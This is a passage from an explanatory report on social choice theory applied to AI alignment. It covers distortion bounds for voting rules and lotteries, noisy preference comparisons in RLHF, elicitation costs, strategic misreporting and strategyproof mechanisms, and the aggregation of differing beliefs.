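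The lowest distortion that a lottery can guarantee is now known to within about 0.012. Picking a random person's favourite has a distortion of 3 − 2/n for n people, according to the survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021). Researchers had conjectured that the best possible value was 2, until *Metric Distortion Bounds for Randomized Social Choice* (2021) constructed elections in which no lottery can guarantee a distortion below about 2.1126. The best upper bound fell from 2.753 to 2.5, then to Shah's 2.1441, and then to 2.1248 in Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*. Shah obtained his proofs with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Cai and colleagues credit the main ideas of their analysis to that model and GPT-6 Astra.

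The guarantee depends on how much the rule sees. The first two values below are in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026), and the others come from Cai and colleagues:

| What a randomized rule sees | Best possible metric distortion |
|---|---|
| Which option wins each pairwise majority vote | 4 |
| The vote shares in each pair | 3 |
| How people rank each set of three | 7/3 ≈ 2.33 |
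| Everyone's full ranking | Between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |

These numbers stay the same however many options there are, but they depend on the assumption about distances. Under that assumption, if Ana is close to both the gym and the restaurant, and Ben is close to the restaurant, then Ben can't be far from the gym. The earlier table of utilities violates this, because Ana gave the gym 10 and the restaurant 9, while Ben gave the restaurant 10 and the gym 0. A delegate that advises people on their lives will meet many whose preferences violate the assumption in the same way.

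### How much noisy comparisons lose

Another response is to take people's mistakes into account. In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses x over z with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(z))), where η measures how reliably people choose the option they value more. As η increases, their choices go from nearly random to almost always matching their preferences, even when they value one option only slightly more.

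Reliable answers sound like an advantage, but they hide intensity, because only people's mistakes show how large the gap is.

Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 once η is above about 5. Their proof hides the best option among many others. For example, let η = 10, and suppose that 4.8 per cent of people value option a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and every other option at 0.01. The enthusiasts almost always choose a, and the others choose against it only 52.5 per cent of the time, so a wins half its comparisons. All the other pairs split evenly too. The data are the same whichever option plays the part of a, so a rule can only guess. But a has an average utility of 0.048, and each other option has 0.0095, so with many options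 a guess loses a factor of about 5.

Nash learning, which trains a model that no other model beats on average, matches this bound exactly. The proof replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(η(u − v)) − ½ ≤ η(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η.

Here 1/4 is the steepest slope of the logistic curve, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and η. Let W be the average utility of the Nash-trained model and W* that of the best possible model. Averaging over people and answers turns the left side into the Nash-trained model's vote share against the best model, minus one half. This can't be negative, because no model beats the Nash-trained one. Therefore 0 ≤ W/4 − ℓW*, so W*/W is at most 1/(4ℓ), which matches the lower bound.

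Reward fitting does somewhat worse. With no penalty for leaving the original model, it settles on the answer with the highest Borda score, and Gölz and colleagues could show only that its distortion lies between about η and order η². Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, have since brought the upper bound for the Borda count down to twice the best possible value, when the count comes from full rankings and so weighs all pairs evenly:

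| η | Chance of choosing the better option, gap of 0.1 | Same, gap of 1 | Best possible distortion | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 1.08 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 62% | 99.3% | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 73% | 99.995% | 5.00 | 10.00 |

Noise also changes which voting rules look good. Alipour and Goyal prove the same upper bound for the Copeland rule, so developers who reduce split judgements to the majority's choice keep this guarantee. Plurality is the best deterministic rule when people make no mistakes, but with noise it can lose welfare by a factor that grows exponentially with η, up to a limit set by the number of options. Following a randomly chosen person can be even worse. If everyone values one option slightly and the other 99 not at all, each person's noisy first choice is almost random, and the rule picks that option only about 1 per cent of the time.

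### The penalty for leaving the original model

RLHF usually penalizes a model for moving away from the original, so the fair comparison is with the best model that moves no further from the original than the trained model does. By this standard, Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but the loss from reward fitting can grow exponentially with η.

Gölz and colleagues prove this with three answers. In a version with numbers filled in, η is 10, and people have these utilities:

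| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 people in 10,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.0002 | Almost 1 |

Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b wins about 2.5 in 10,000 comparisons with c and a wins about 2.2, because the two enthusiasts for b are so reliable. If c appears in the data 25,000 times as often as a or b, these rare wins outweigh the direct comparisons between a and b, and the fit gives b a higher reward than a. This does no harm if the model can answer c. But if the original model almost never produces c, the penalty keeps c rare. Training then favours b over a, and people get about one five-hundredth of the welfare they could have had.

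The example requires the answers people compared to differ greatly from those the original model gives. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. They find that if the compared answers come from the original model, reward fitting with capped rewards has distortion of only order η, which is the best possible up to a constant. Developers therefore have good reason to collect new comparisons of their own model's answers instead of reusing judgements of another model's.

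How people encounter the options also matters for leaderboards. On the website Chatbot Arena, users vote between the answers of two anonymous language models, and the site ranks the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Gölz and colleagues warn that the top model could be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one. They also note that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, which could in theory make the gap unlimited.

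All these figures are worst cases, and distortion can be much lower on ordinary data. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for whichever group of drinkers it served worst. The paper's own method, which gives different groups different lotteries, reduced this to 1.08. It extends the optimal worst-case guarantee to every group on a list drawn up in advance, even if the groups overlap. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite that the model is free to choose, the group's distortion approaches 1.

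### Questions that reveal more

Asking each person two questions can distinguish populations that look the same after a single comparison. Suppose everyone in the first example chooses between y and z twice, with independent random slips each time. In the first population, 48 per cent of people give two different answers, but in the second only 30 per cent do, because the strong opponents of y always choose z. People may remember their first answer and repeat it, so it is better to ask about different pairs and see which answers tend to occur together.

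Halpern and colleagues report that when people's preferences follow a linear model, two comparisons per person are enough, under mild conditions, to identify the whole distribution of preferences in the population. The developer can then pursue aims other than the highest average, such as giving priority to answers that work for everybody. One comparison per person can't show, for example, that an answer worth 2 to everyone benefits people more equally than one with the same average that is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest.

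Using the extra information may be uncomfortable, however, because it can require a delegate to choose an option that a majority rejects in every comparison, on the grounds that a few people care about it a great deal. In the hidden-option example, a second comparison could reveal the small group that cares about a. But a slight change to the numbers would make a lose every majority vote, and Gölz and colleagues prove that the limit of about η/2 still applies to any rule that gives such an option no more than an equal share of the lottery.

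Developers could also ask people to pick the best of three answers. If the third answer takes votes almost entirely from y rather than z, the same people probably like both y and the new answer. According to Halpern and colleagues, such choices reveal essentially the whole distribution of preferences in one model of this kind, under certain conditions. They also mention response times, which can indicate how strong a preference is when the choice itself does not. A quick choice may mean a strong preference, or it may mean that the texts were short.

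The most direct approach is to ask people how strongly they prefer some options to others. Shah summarises research in which people rank m options and then state their exact utility for a few of them. With k such questions per person, the distortion is at most of order m^(1/k). For 10,000 options, four questions therefore bring it down to at most order 10, compared with order 100 for the best lottery based on rankings alone. People often find exact utilities hard to state, but they may be able to say which options are worth at least a certain amount to them. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (2026) shows that t such threshold questions give a distortion of order m^(1/(t+1)) when a lottery picks one winner. Apart from constant factors, one threshold question is therefore as good as a full ranking, and three are as good as four exact utilities.

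These guarantees assume honest answers, and questions about intensity make exaggeration easy.

### The cost of asking

Even when people are honest and patient, the number of questions they have to answer can be a limit. Computer scientists measure it in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Naming a favourite among 100 options takes 7 bits, and a full ranking takes 525. In *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules* (2005), Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm asked how many bits are needed to find the winner under various rules if the questions are chosen as well as possible. For the Borda count, the worst case is within a constant factor of sending everyone's complete ranking, so choosing better questions can't reduce the number much if the aim is to find the exact winner.

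It can save a great deal if the aim is a good outcome. Shah reports the trade-off between distortion and bits when designers are free to choose the questions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a distortion of d requires

- m/d bits per person if everyone gets the same fixed questions
- m/d³ bits per person if the questions are partly random.

For 1,000 options and a distortion of 10, the two formulas give 100 bits and 1 bit. The logarithmic factors make the true numbers larger, but a complete ranking takes about 8,500 bits and guarantees only a distortion of order √1000 ≈ 32. Most of those bits record details that hardly affect welfare, such as whether an option is in 700th or 701st place.

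Communication becomes a much more serious obstacle when options are combinations of things. If a delegate divides 30 items between Ana and Ben, each could receive any of about a billion bundles, and a bundle's value may differ from the sum of its parts. A left shoe, for example, is worth little without the right one. Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal proved in *The Communication Requirements of Efficient Allocations and Supporting Prices* (2006) that finding the best division can require communication that grows exponentially with the number of items.

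A small example shows why. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing 30 items. Ana values any bundle of more than 15 items at 1, any bundle of fewer than 15 at 0, and each bundle of exactly 15 arbitrarily at 0 or 1. Ben gets 0 from any division that gives Ana 1, and 1 from any division that gives her 0, so every division is worth exactly 1 in total. But if Ben valued a single bundle of 15 at 1 instead of 0, one division would be worth 2. There are 155,117,520 bundles of 15 items, and in the worst case Ana and Ben must exchange at least that many bits to rule out a division worth 2. Since 1 is half of 2, guaranteeing even slightly more than half of the achievable benefit also takes at least that many bits.

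The construction depends on the bundles' values having no pattern. If each bundle is worth the sum of its items' values, the delegate needs only 30 numbers from Ana and 30 from Ben, and it gives each item to whoever values it more.

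## Getting honest answers: manipulation and its remedies

People can gain by misreporting a plain ranking, as well as by exaggerating how much they care. In the job example, three people rank answer A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. Suppose a Borda count decides, with 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, and the answer earlier in the alphabet wins any tie. If everyone is honest, B beats A by 7 points to 6. But if one of the three claims to prefer A, then C, then B, she takes a point away from B, and A wins the tie at 6.

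| What people report | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| One of the three reports A, C, B | 6 | 6 | 3 | A |
| All three report A, C, B | 6 | 4 | 5 | A |
| All three report A, C, B, and the other two report C, B, A | 6 | 2 | 7 | C |

The lie works for one person, but if all three tell it, the other two can respond by putting C first. C then wins, although all five people prefer B to C.

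### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that almost no voting rule is strategyproof. If a rule accepts every preference profile, always picks a single winner, and allows at least three options to win, then either the same person's favourite among those options always wins, or someone can sometimes gain by lying. With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof.

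The original proofs relied on Arrow's theorem. A later proof by Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg is easier to follow. Suppose there are two passengers, Ana and Ben, and three destinations, and neither passenger can ever gain by lying. Ben's menu is the set of destinations he can still reach by varying his own report once Ana has reported a ranking. The outcome must always be his favourite destination on the menu, because otherwise he would gain by submitting a report that leads to it. The same is true of Ana and her menu, which depends on Ben's report.

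- Ana's favourite is always on Ben's menu. Say it is the gym. The gym wins under some pair of reports, so there is a report by Ben that puts it on Ana's menu. If Ben makes that report, Ana gets the gym.
- Only Ana's first choice affects Ben's menu. Suppose she puts the gym first, and Ben can get home after one ordering of her other two destinations but not after the other. If Ben ranks home first and the gym second, the car goes home in one case and to the gym in the other. When Ana's honest ranking is the one that leads home, she gains by switching the two.
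- Ben's menu contains either one destination or all three. Suppose it contained only the gym and the restaurant when Ana's favourite was the gym. If Ana ranks home second, and Ben ranks home first and the restaurant second, they go to the restaurant, which is her last choice. She would gain by claiming that home is her favourite. That would put home on Ben's menu, and he would get it.
- The size of the menu doesn't depend on Ana's favourite. Suppose Ben could get only the gym when she put the gym first, but anything when she put home first. If she prefers home, then the gym, then the restaurant, and Ben wants the restaurant, he gets it. She would gain by claiming to want the gym most, which would leave him no alternative.

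If Ben's menu always contains one destination, that destination is Ana's favourite, and she is the dictator. If it always contains all three, Ben is the dictator. The result extends to more people and options by induction.

Gibbard's own theorem is broader and covers any procedure in which each person chooses from a finite list of actions and the actions together determine one outcome. If at least three outcomes are possible and nobody is a dictator, someone will sometimes have no action that is best whatever the others do. In approval voting, for example, people approve as many options as they like, and the option with the most approvals wins. Suppose Ana ranks the gym first, the restaurant second and home third. Her best ballot depends on how the others vote. If the gym and the restaurant are level without her vote, she should approve only the gym. If the restaurant and home are level and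 the gym is far behind, she should approve the restaurant as well.

The theorem also applies to grades and ratings, and even to a typed conversation with the delegate, since there are only finitely many messages of a given length. So a delegate can't avoid it just by asking better questions.

Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give several reasons to worry about strategic voting, though some scholars argue that it does little harm in a democracy. People who know more about how others will vote gain influence, and everyone wastes effort on strategy. A popular option can also lose because everyone expects it to lose, and the votes then hide how popular it was. This loss of information would be especially harmful for a delegate, which might use false rankings from one decision as evidence of what people want in the next.

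The designer could also strategise on people's behalf. According to the revelation principle, if a procedure leads to a stable pattern of strategic behaviour, the designer can reach the same outcome by asking people for their preferences and working out what each would have done. People then have no reason to lie, provided that the others are honest and the designer has correctly modelled what each person believes about the rest. This guarantee is weaker than strategyproofness, which holds whatever anyone believes.

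### Simple preferences and random choices

The median avoids the theorem when preferences are single-peaked. Suppose Ana likes a car temperature of 18 degrees best, Ben 21 and Chloe 24. If the car uses the average of their reports, Ana can report 9 degrees and bring the temperature down from 21 to 18. If the car uses the median, reporting 9 changes nothing. She can move the median only by reporting more than 21, which takes the temperature further from the 18 she wants.

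This remedy is more limited when the passengers choose several things at once. The car can take the median temperature and the median music volume separately, and this is strategyproof if nobody's preferred volume depends on the temperature. But the economists Kim Border and James Jordan showed that if preferences can involve even slight dependencies of this sort, only dictatorships are both strategyproof and certain to pick an option that everyone ranks first. Requiring people to submit single-peaked rankings doesn't help either because, as Conitzer and Walsh point out, it forces everyone with other preferences to misreport them.

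Choosing at random allows a few more strategyproof rules. Gibbard proved in 1977 that every strategyproof lottery is a mixture of rules in which at most one person's vote matters and rules in which only two options can win. Under his strict definition of strategyproof, honesty must maximise a person's expected utility for every set of utilities that fits their ranking.

A random dictatorship, which picks the favorite option of a randomly chosen person, meets this standard. So does drawing two options at random and holding a majority vote between them. In the job example, this second method gives A a two-thirds chance of winning and B one-third. But if there were four answers and everyone preferred A and B to C and D, one draw in six would leave people choosing between C and D. With three or more options, random dictatorship is the only strategyproof lottery that never picks an option when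 everyone prefers another. Maximal lotteries also never pick such an option, but they aren't random dictatorships, so they can't be strategyproof.

### Paying for influence

Money offers another exit, because it can make people bear the cost of getting their way. Suppose the car can take route A or route B. Route A is worth 10 dollars more than B to Ana and 5 dollars more to Ben, but 12 dollars less to Chloe. The total is +3, so the car should take A. Under the pivotal mechanism, which Edward Clarke proposed in 1971, each person pays for the loss that their report causes the others:

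| | Value of A over B | Total for the other two | Route without this person | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +10 | −7 | B | 7 |
| Ben | +5 | −2 | B | 2 |
| Chloe | −12 | +15 | A | 0 |

Ana's report affects which route the car takes, but not the price of changing it. Route A costs her 7 dollars whether she reports 8 or 800, so she wants it exactly when it is worth more than 7 dollars to her. If she reports honestly, she gets A in exactly those cases. The same reasoning applies to everyone, whatever the others report.

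The mechanism collects 9 dollars, and returning the money can weaken the incentive to report honestly. Suppose the car refunds it equally, 3 dollars to each passenger. If Ana reports 8 instead of 10, the car still takes A and she still pays 7, but Ben now pays 4 instead of 2. The total rises to 11 dollars and her refund to 3.67.

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that no refund can fix this in general. If people can value the options in any way, no mechanism can always choose the most valuable option, make honesty everyone's best policy whatever the others report, and keep all the money within the group.

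With two people, the proof takes a few lines. Let v₁ and v₂ be their values for A over B, and let W(v₁, v₂) be v₁ + v₂ or 0, whichever is larger. This is the total benefit if the mechanism chooses well. Green and Laffont showed that, under any such mechanism, each person must end up with W minus an amount that depends only on the other's report. Call these amounts h₁(v₂) and h₂(v₁). If no money leaves the group, the two people's final benefits add up to W, so

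2W − h₁(v₂) − h₂(v₁) = W, and therefore W = h₁(v₂) + h₂(v₁).

For any function of this form, W(1, 1) + W(−1, −1) = W(1, −1) + W(−1, 1). But the left side is 2 and the right side is 0.

The car could give the money to someone outside the group, but if the recipient were the company that runs the car, the company would profit from disagreements among its passengers. The mechanism also fails against collusion. If Ana and Ben both report 100, neither report alone changes the route, so the car takes A and nobody pays. Because the mechanism measures benefits in dollars, it also gives more weight to people who can afford to pay more.

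Designers can settle for a weaker form of honesty, in which telling the truth is best on average when the others are also honest. Payments can then balance exactly, but some people may expect to lose by taking part. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this problem is unavoidable in bargaining. They considered a seller and a buyer of one item who each know only their own value for it. The two values are independent and come from continuous ranges that overlap. No mechanism can meet four conditions:

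- They trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does.
- Honesty is best on average for each of them when the other is honest.
- Neither expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider has to add money.

Suppose an item is worth 30 dollars to the seller and 70 to the buyer. To keep both honest, a mechanism like the pivotal one would charge the buyer the seller's value, 30 dollars, and pay the seller the buyer's value, 70 dollars. Someone else would have to supply the other 40 dollars. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 dollars, the best mechanism without a subsidy lets them trade only when the buyer values the item at least 25 dollars more than the seller does, and it achieves about 84 per cent of the possible gains. A delegate that arranges exchanges between its principals faces the same loss unless it can subsidise them or force them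 to take part.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts pivotal payments to a company that trains one language model for clients with different preferences. It shows that if the company maximises the total reward that clients report, a client can usually do better by misreporting, so payments are needed to make reporting honest.

Developers could also pay annotators according to how their answers relate to other people's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes older schemes of this type, which reward honest opinions even when nobody can check them against a correct answer. These schemes suit annotators who mainly want the money, but someone who cares a great deal about how the model behaves may be willing to give up the payment to influence it.

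### Can a rule be too hard to manipulate?

A rule might be safe in practice if finding a successful lie took too long. *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) proposed this defence, but first showed that many common rules lack it. Suppose a manipulator knows everyone else's vote. She puts her favourite first and fills each lower place with any option that doesn't stop the favourite from winning. In the job example, she puts A first, finds that B would win if ranked second, and puts C there instead. For plurality, the Borda count and the Copeland rule, this procedure finds a successful lie whenever there is one.

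A manipulator can't work out how to vote by filling in a ranking one place at a time under a version of the Copeland rule that breaks ties much as chess tournaments do. If several options win the same number of majority contests, the winner is the one whose defeated rivals won the most contests in total. Moving one option up the ranking can therefore help another indirectly.

Bartholdi and colleagues prove that finding a successful lie under this rule is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed lie quickly, but a fast way to find one would also give a fast way to solve every other problem whose answers are quick to check. "Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into an election that the manipulator can win only by solving the puzzle. Bartholdi and James Orlin later proved that manipulation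 is also NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as these problems, under the system that Oakland used for its school board election.

If P ≠ NP, no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem. The P versus NP question is still open, so these results stand. Some researchers relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025) used it and an even stronger version to argue that brute force is essentially the best way to solve many problems of election control, in which someone influences the result without casting a false vote. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted both hypotheses with a machine-checked proof, which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). These bounds have therefore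 lost their support, and faster methods may exist, even if they still take longer than any fixed power of the problem's size.

NP-hardness is weak protection, because it describes only how hard the worst cases become as the number of options grows. With five options there are only 120 rankings, and a manipulator can try them all. With twenty there are more than 2 × 10¹⁸, but Conitzer and Walsh describe a method for the Oakland system whose running time grows only as 1.62^m for m options, or about 15,000 for twenty. In experiments, Toby Walsh often found manipulations quickly even with hundreds of options, and the results increased his doubts that complexity is any sort of barrier (*Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*, 2010). Coalitions face harder calculations. Under the Borda count, for instance, finding a manipulation is easy for one voter but NP-hard for two who act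 together.

Mathematicians have also asked how often a lie can succeed. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, proved that a random lie by a random voter has a non-negligible chance of success if the rule isn't close to a dictatorship or to a choice between two options. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, extended the result to any number of options. If votes are uniformly random, the chance that someone can gain by lying is at least

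ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶)

for n voters and k options, where ε is the share of profiles on which the rule's result would have to change to make it strategyproof.

The formula is useless as an estimate, giving about 10⁻¹⁸⁰ for five voters, three options and ε = 0.1. Mossel and Rácz wanted to rule out the possibility that manipulable profiles become exponentially rare as elections grow, which would have made computational hardness a much more useful defence against manipulation. They weren't trying to find the best numbers. They also show that a voter can find a successful lie with non-negligible probability by shuffling four neighbouring options in a ranking. Real votes are not uniformly random, so the theorem doesn't establish how often manipulation would succeed among a delegate's actual principals.

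Manipulators' lack of information may protect a voting rule better than their lack of computing power, because most of these results assume that the manipulator knows how everyone else will vote. But passengers who share a car every evening will soon learn each other's preferences.

### Strategic answers in AI training

Fitting a reward function to comparisons ranks answers by their Borda scores under ideal conditions, so the lie in the job example also works on a reward model. If one of the three annotators falsely reports preferring C to B, A and B get equal rewards. If a second does the same, A gets a higher reward than B.

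Misreporting is still mostly a theoretical danger. An earlier version of *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* describes it as not yet a major issue for chatbots, but likely to matter more as AI makes more consequential decisions.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study how much damage manipulation can do. In their model, each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the developer wants to maximise the average reward across annotators. They examine two methods designed for people with diverse preferences and find that neither is strategyproof. Under one of them, a single dishonest annotator can reduce the average reward from nearly the maximum to almost nothing by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

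They then prove that with k annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, however much data it has. They do this by translating training into voting and applying the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The method must either follow one fixed annotator, who may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, or choose between two fixed options, which may both be nearly worthless. A random dictatorship achieves the 1/k limit if no outcome is worth less than 0 to anyone, because each annotator has a 1/k chance of getting their favourite.

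The bound is so low because it must hold for every possible set of features and options. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore add an assumption that the developer can adjust the model's average level of each feature independently of the others. They estimate each annotator's weights separately and take the median for each feature. To allow for errors in the estimates, they consider a range of plausible weights for each annotator and choose the model that does best under the least favourable medians.

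The result is approximately strategyproof. With d features and n comparisons from each of k annotators, and leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible behaviours,

- nobody can gain more than about √(d/n) by lying
- the loss of welfare is at most about √(d/k) + k√(d/n).

If each annotator answers four times as many questions, the possible gain from lying falls by half. Recruiting more annotators reduces the first part of the loss but increases the second. To double the number of annotators without increasing the second part, the developer needs four times as many answers from each, or eight times as many in total.

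The first part of the loss comes from using the median instead of the average. The median makes exaggeration pointless, but it also ignores how strongly people feel. This part of the loss shrinks as the group grows only if the median approaches the average. If two-thirds of people give a feature a weight of −1 and the rest give it +10, the average is about 2.7, but the median is −1 regardless of the group's size. The method would then push the model away from a feature that benefits people overall. The independence assumption can also fail, since a model usually can't make its answers both more detailed and much shorter.

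Another approach is to train a neural network to act as the mechanism and penalize it for the most anyone could gain by lying. Researchers have used this mainly for auctions. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) warn that the training has to search for the best lie and may miss it. A mechanism can then seem strategyproof during training but fail when someone searches harder.

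The later version of *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, from August 2026, describes the structure that every strategyproof method must have when rewards are linear in fixed features. Each person has a menu of possible model behaviours that depends only on the other people's reports, and the method must select a behaviour that is every person's favourite on their own menu. Economists call this an option-set mechanism. The menus work like those in the proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, but linear rewards restrict people's preferences, so a menu can contain more than one behaviour without containing all of them. The result doesn't include a way to construct the menus. Finding an explicit description of all strategyproof methods has long been an open problem, even for lotteries over a few options.

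The paper does identify one large family of rules under which nobody gains by lying. These rules apply when the model repeatedly has to choose between two responses. People vote separately on each choice, and an extra vote for a response never makes it less likely to be chosen. Exaggeration is useless because the votes record only which response each person prefers. Random dictatorship and majority voting on each choice both belong to this family.

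Ordinary RLHF belongs to it too if people always choose the response they prefer, without random mistakes, and the model faces the same choices in use as in training. The job example violates the second condition. A false answer about B and C helps the person who gives it because the model will later have to choose among all three answers.

A random dictatorship can lose almost all the welfare that could be gained over choosing responses at random. This happens when a few people care intensely about something and nearly everyone else has a weak preference the other way. An analysis of real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, road accidents and chatbot responses (the last from 2,387 annotators) found limited losses in all four, because people's preferences didn't follow this worst-case pattern. But the data came from research studies, and people might disagree more sharply about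 a delegate's decisions if they expected to live with the results.

### Changing the result without lying

A strategyproof rule protects only against false reports. Suppose the car uses the median favourite temperature, and Ana brings two friends who also like 18 degrees best. The five favourites are now 18, 18, 18, 21 and 24, so the median drops from 21 to 18 even though everyone has told the truth.

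*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) examines how people could bias an AI that follows society's values. Someone has to decide who counts as a member of society, how to measure their values, and how to combine them. Whoever makes these decisions can make them in ways that favour their own views. They might count only their allies, ask loaded questions, or draw group boundaries to their advantage, as politicians do when they gerrymander. Each choice may be ethically defensible even if the reason for making it isn't.

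People without any authority over the design can also change whose values count. They can discourage opponents from taking part, or even kill them. An AI that follows the values of everyone currently alive gives a violent group a reason to kill people who disagree. If AI systems count too, someone could outvote everyone else by making copies of one. Baum relies on historical parallels such as voter suppression and genocide, since few AI systems that combine a society's values exist yet.

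Tighter rules can't forbid every attempt to influence the result. Baum defines manipulation broadly enough to include moral education and the campaign for women's suffrage, which most people would want to allow. Designers therefore need a standard for telling acceptable from unacceptable influence. They can't get it by asking the AI to consult society's values, because they would first have to decide whose values to include and how to measure them.

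## Combining people's beliefs and judgements

Honest people who want the same thing can still disagree about how to get it. Ana and Ben may both want to be home by seven, but Ana thinks the mountain road is icy and Ben doesn't. A delegate that drives them has to judge both how likely ice is and how much each would mind being late.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The task is easiest when everyone agrees on the probabilities. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi studied a group whose members all maximize expected utility. They multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. Harsanyi assumed that the group does the same with a utility function of its own, and that it is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities,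 plus a constant:

U₀ = a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ + b.

To see why, suppose two options are equal in expected utility for each member. Every member is indifferent between them, so the group must be too. The group's expected utility therefore depends only on the members' expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between any two options, each member's expected utility for the toss is halfway between their expected utilities for the two options, and the group's is halfway between its own. With other odds, these averages are weighted by the odds. Only a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, plus a constant, behaves this way.

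If the group only has to be indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, some weights can be negative. If it must also prefer an option whenever some members prefer it and none prefers the alternative, all the weights are positive. The theorem doesn't determine how large the weights should be, so someone still has to compare the members' utilities.

### When beliefs differ

Harsanyi's theorem fails if people disagree about the probabilities. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, considered procedures that meet three conditions:

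- The group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities, and its utilities only on their utilities.
- When the members agree on the probabilities, the group adopts them.
- The group never chooses an option if everyone would prefer another.

They proved that every such procedure takes its probabilities from a single member.

In 1995, the economist Philippe Mongin showed that the problem remains even if the group doesn't combine beliefs and utilities separately. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives a version for two people. Suppose Ana and Ben have different probabilities, and neither utility function is a rescaled or inverted copy of the other. The group has its own probabilities and utilities, and the utility of an outcome doesn't depend on how it came about. If the group must prefer whatever both Ana and Ben prefer, it has to share all of Ana's preferences or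 all of Ben's. If it must also side with one of them whenever the other is indifferent, no group preference meets the conditions.

The proof is a few lines of algebra. Let p₁(s), p₂(s) and p₀(s) be the probabilities that Ana, Ben and the group give to state s, such as "the road is icy". Let u₁, u₂ and u₀ be their utilities, and set all three to zero for some reference outcome. By Harsanyi's argument, the group's expected utility for any plan is a₁ times Ana's plus a₂ times Ben's. For a plan that leads to outcome x in state s and to the reference outcome otherwise, this means

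p₀(s)u₀(x) = a₁p₁(s)u₁(x) + a₂p₂(s)u₂(x).

For a plan that leads to x in every state, it means u₀(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x). Substituting this into the first equation gives

a₁[p₀(s) − p₁(s)]u₁(x) + a₂[p₀(s) − p₂(s)]u₂(x) = 0.

This has to hold for every outcome x, and u₁ and u₂ are not multiples of each other, so both a₁[p₀(s) − p₁(s)] and a₂[p₀(s) − p₂(s)] must be zero in every state. If both weights were nonzero, the group's probabilities would equal both Ana's and Ben's. Theirs differ, so one of them must get no weight.

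The same algebra applies to larger groups if, for each member, there are two outcomes that make a difference only to that member. The group can then give weight only to people whose probabilities are identical to its own.

People are often unsure of their own probabilities, which makes their beliefs easier to combine, but only to a limited extent. If Ana thinks the chance of ice is between 10 and 30 per cent and Ben thinks it is between 20 and 40, a group can respect both by using only the range they share, 20 to 30 per cent, but then it can't rank some options. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, considers people who find some of the probabilities in their range more plausible than others. The group can then give everyone weight only if there is a set of probabilities that they all find most plausible. If Ana's best guess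 is 20 per cent and Ben's is 21, the group has to ignore one of them, even if each finds the other's figure almost as plausible.

### Agreement for contradictory reasons

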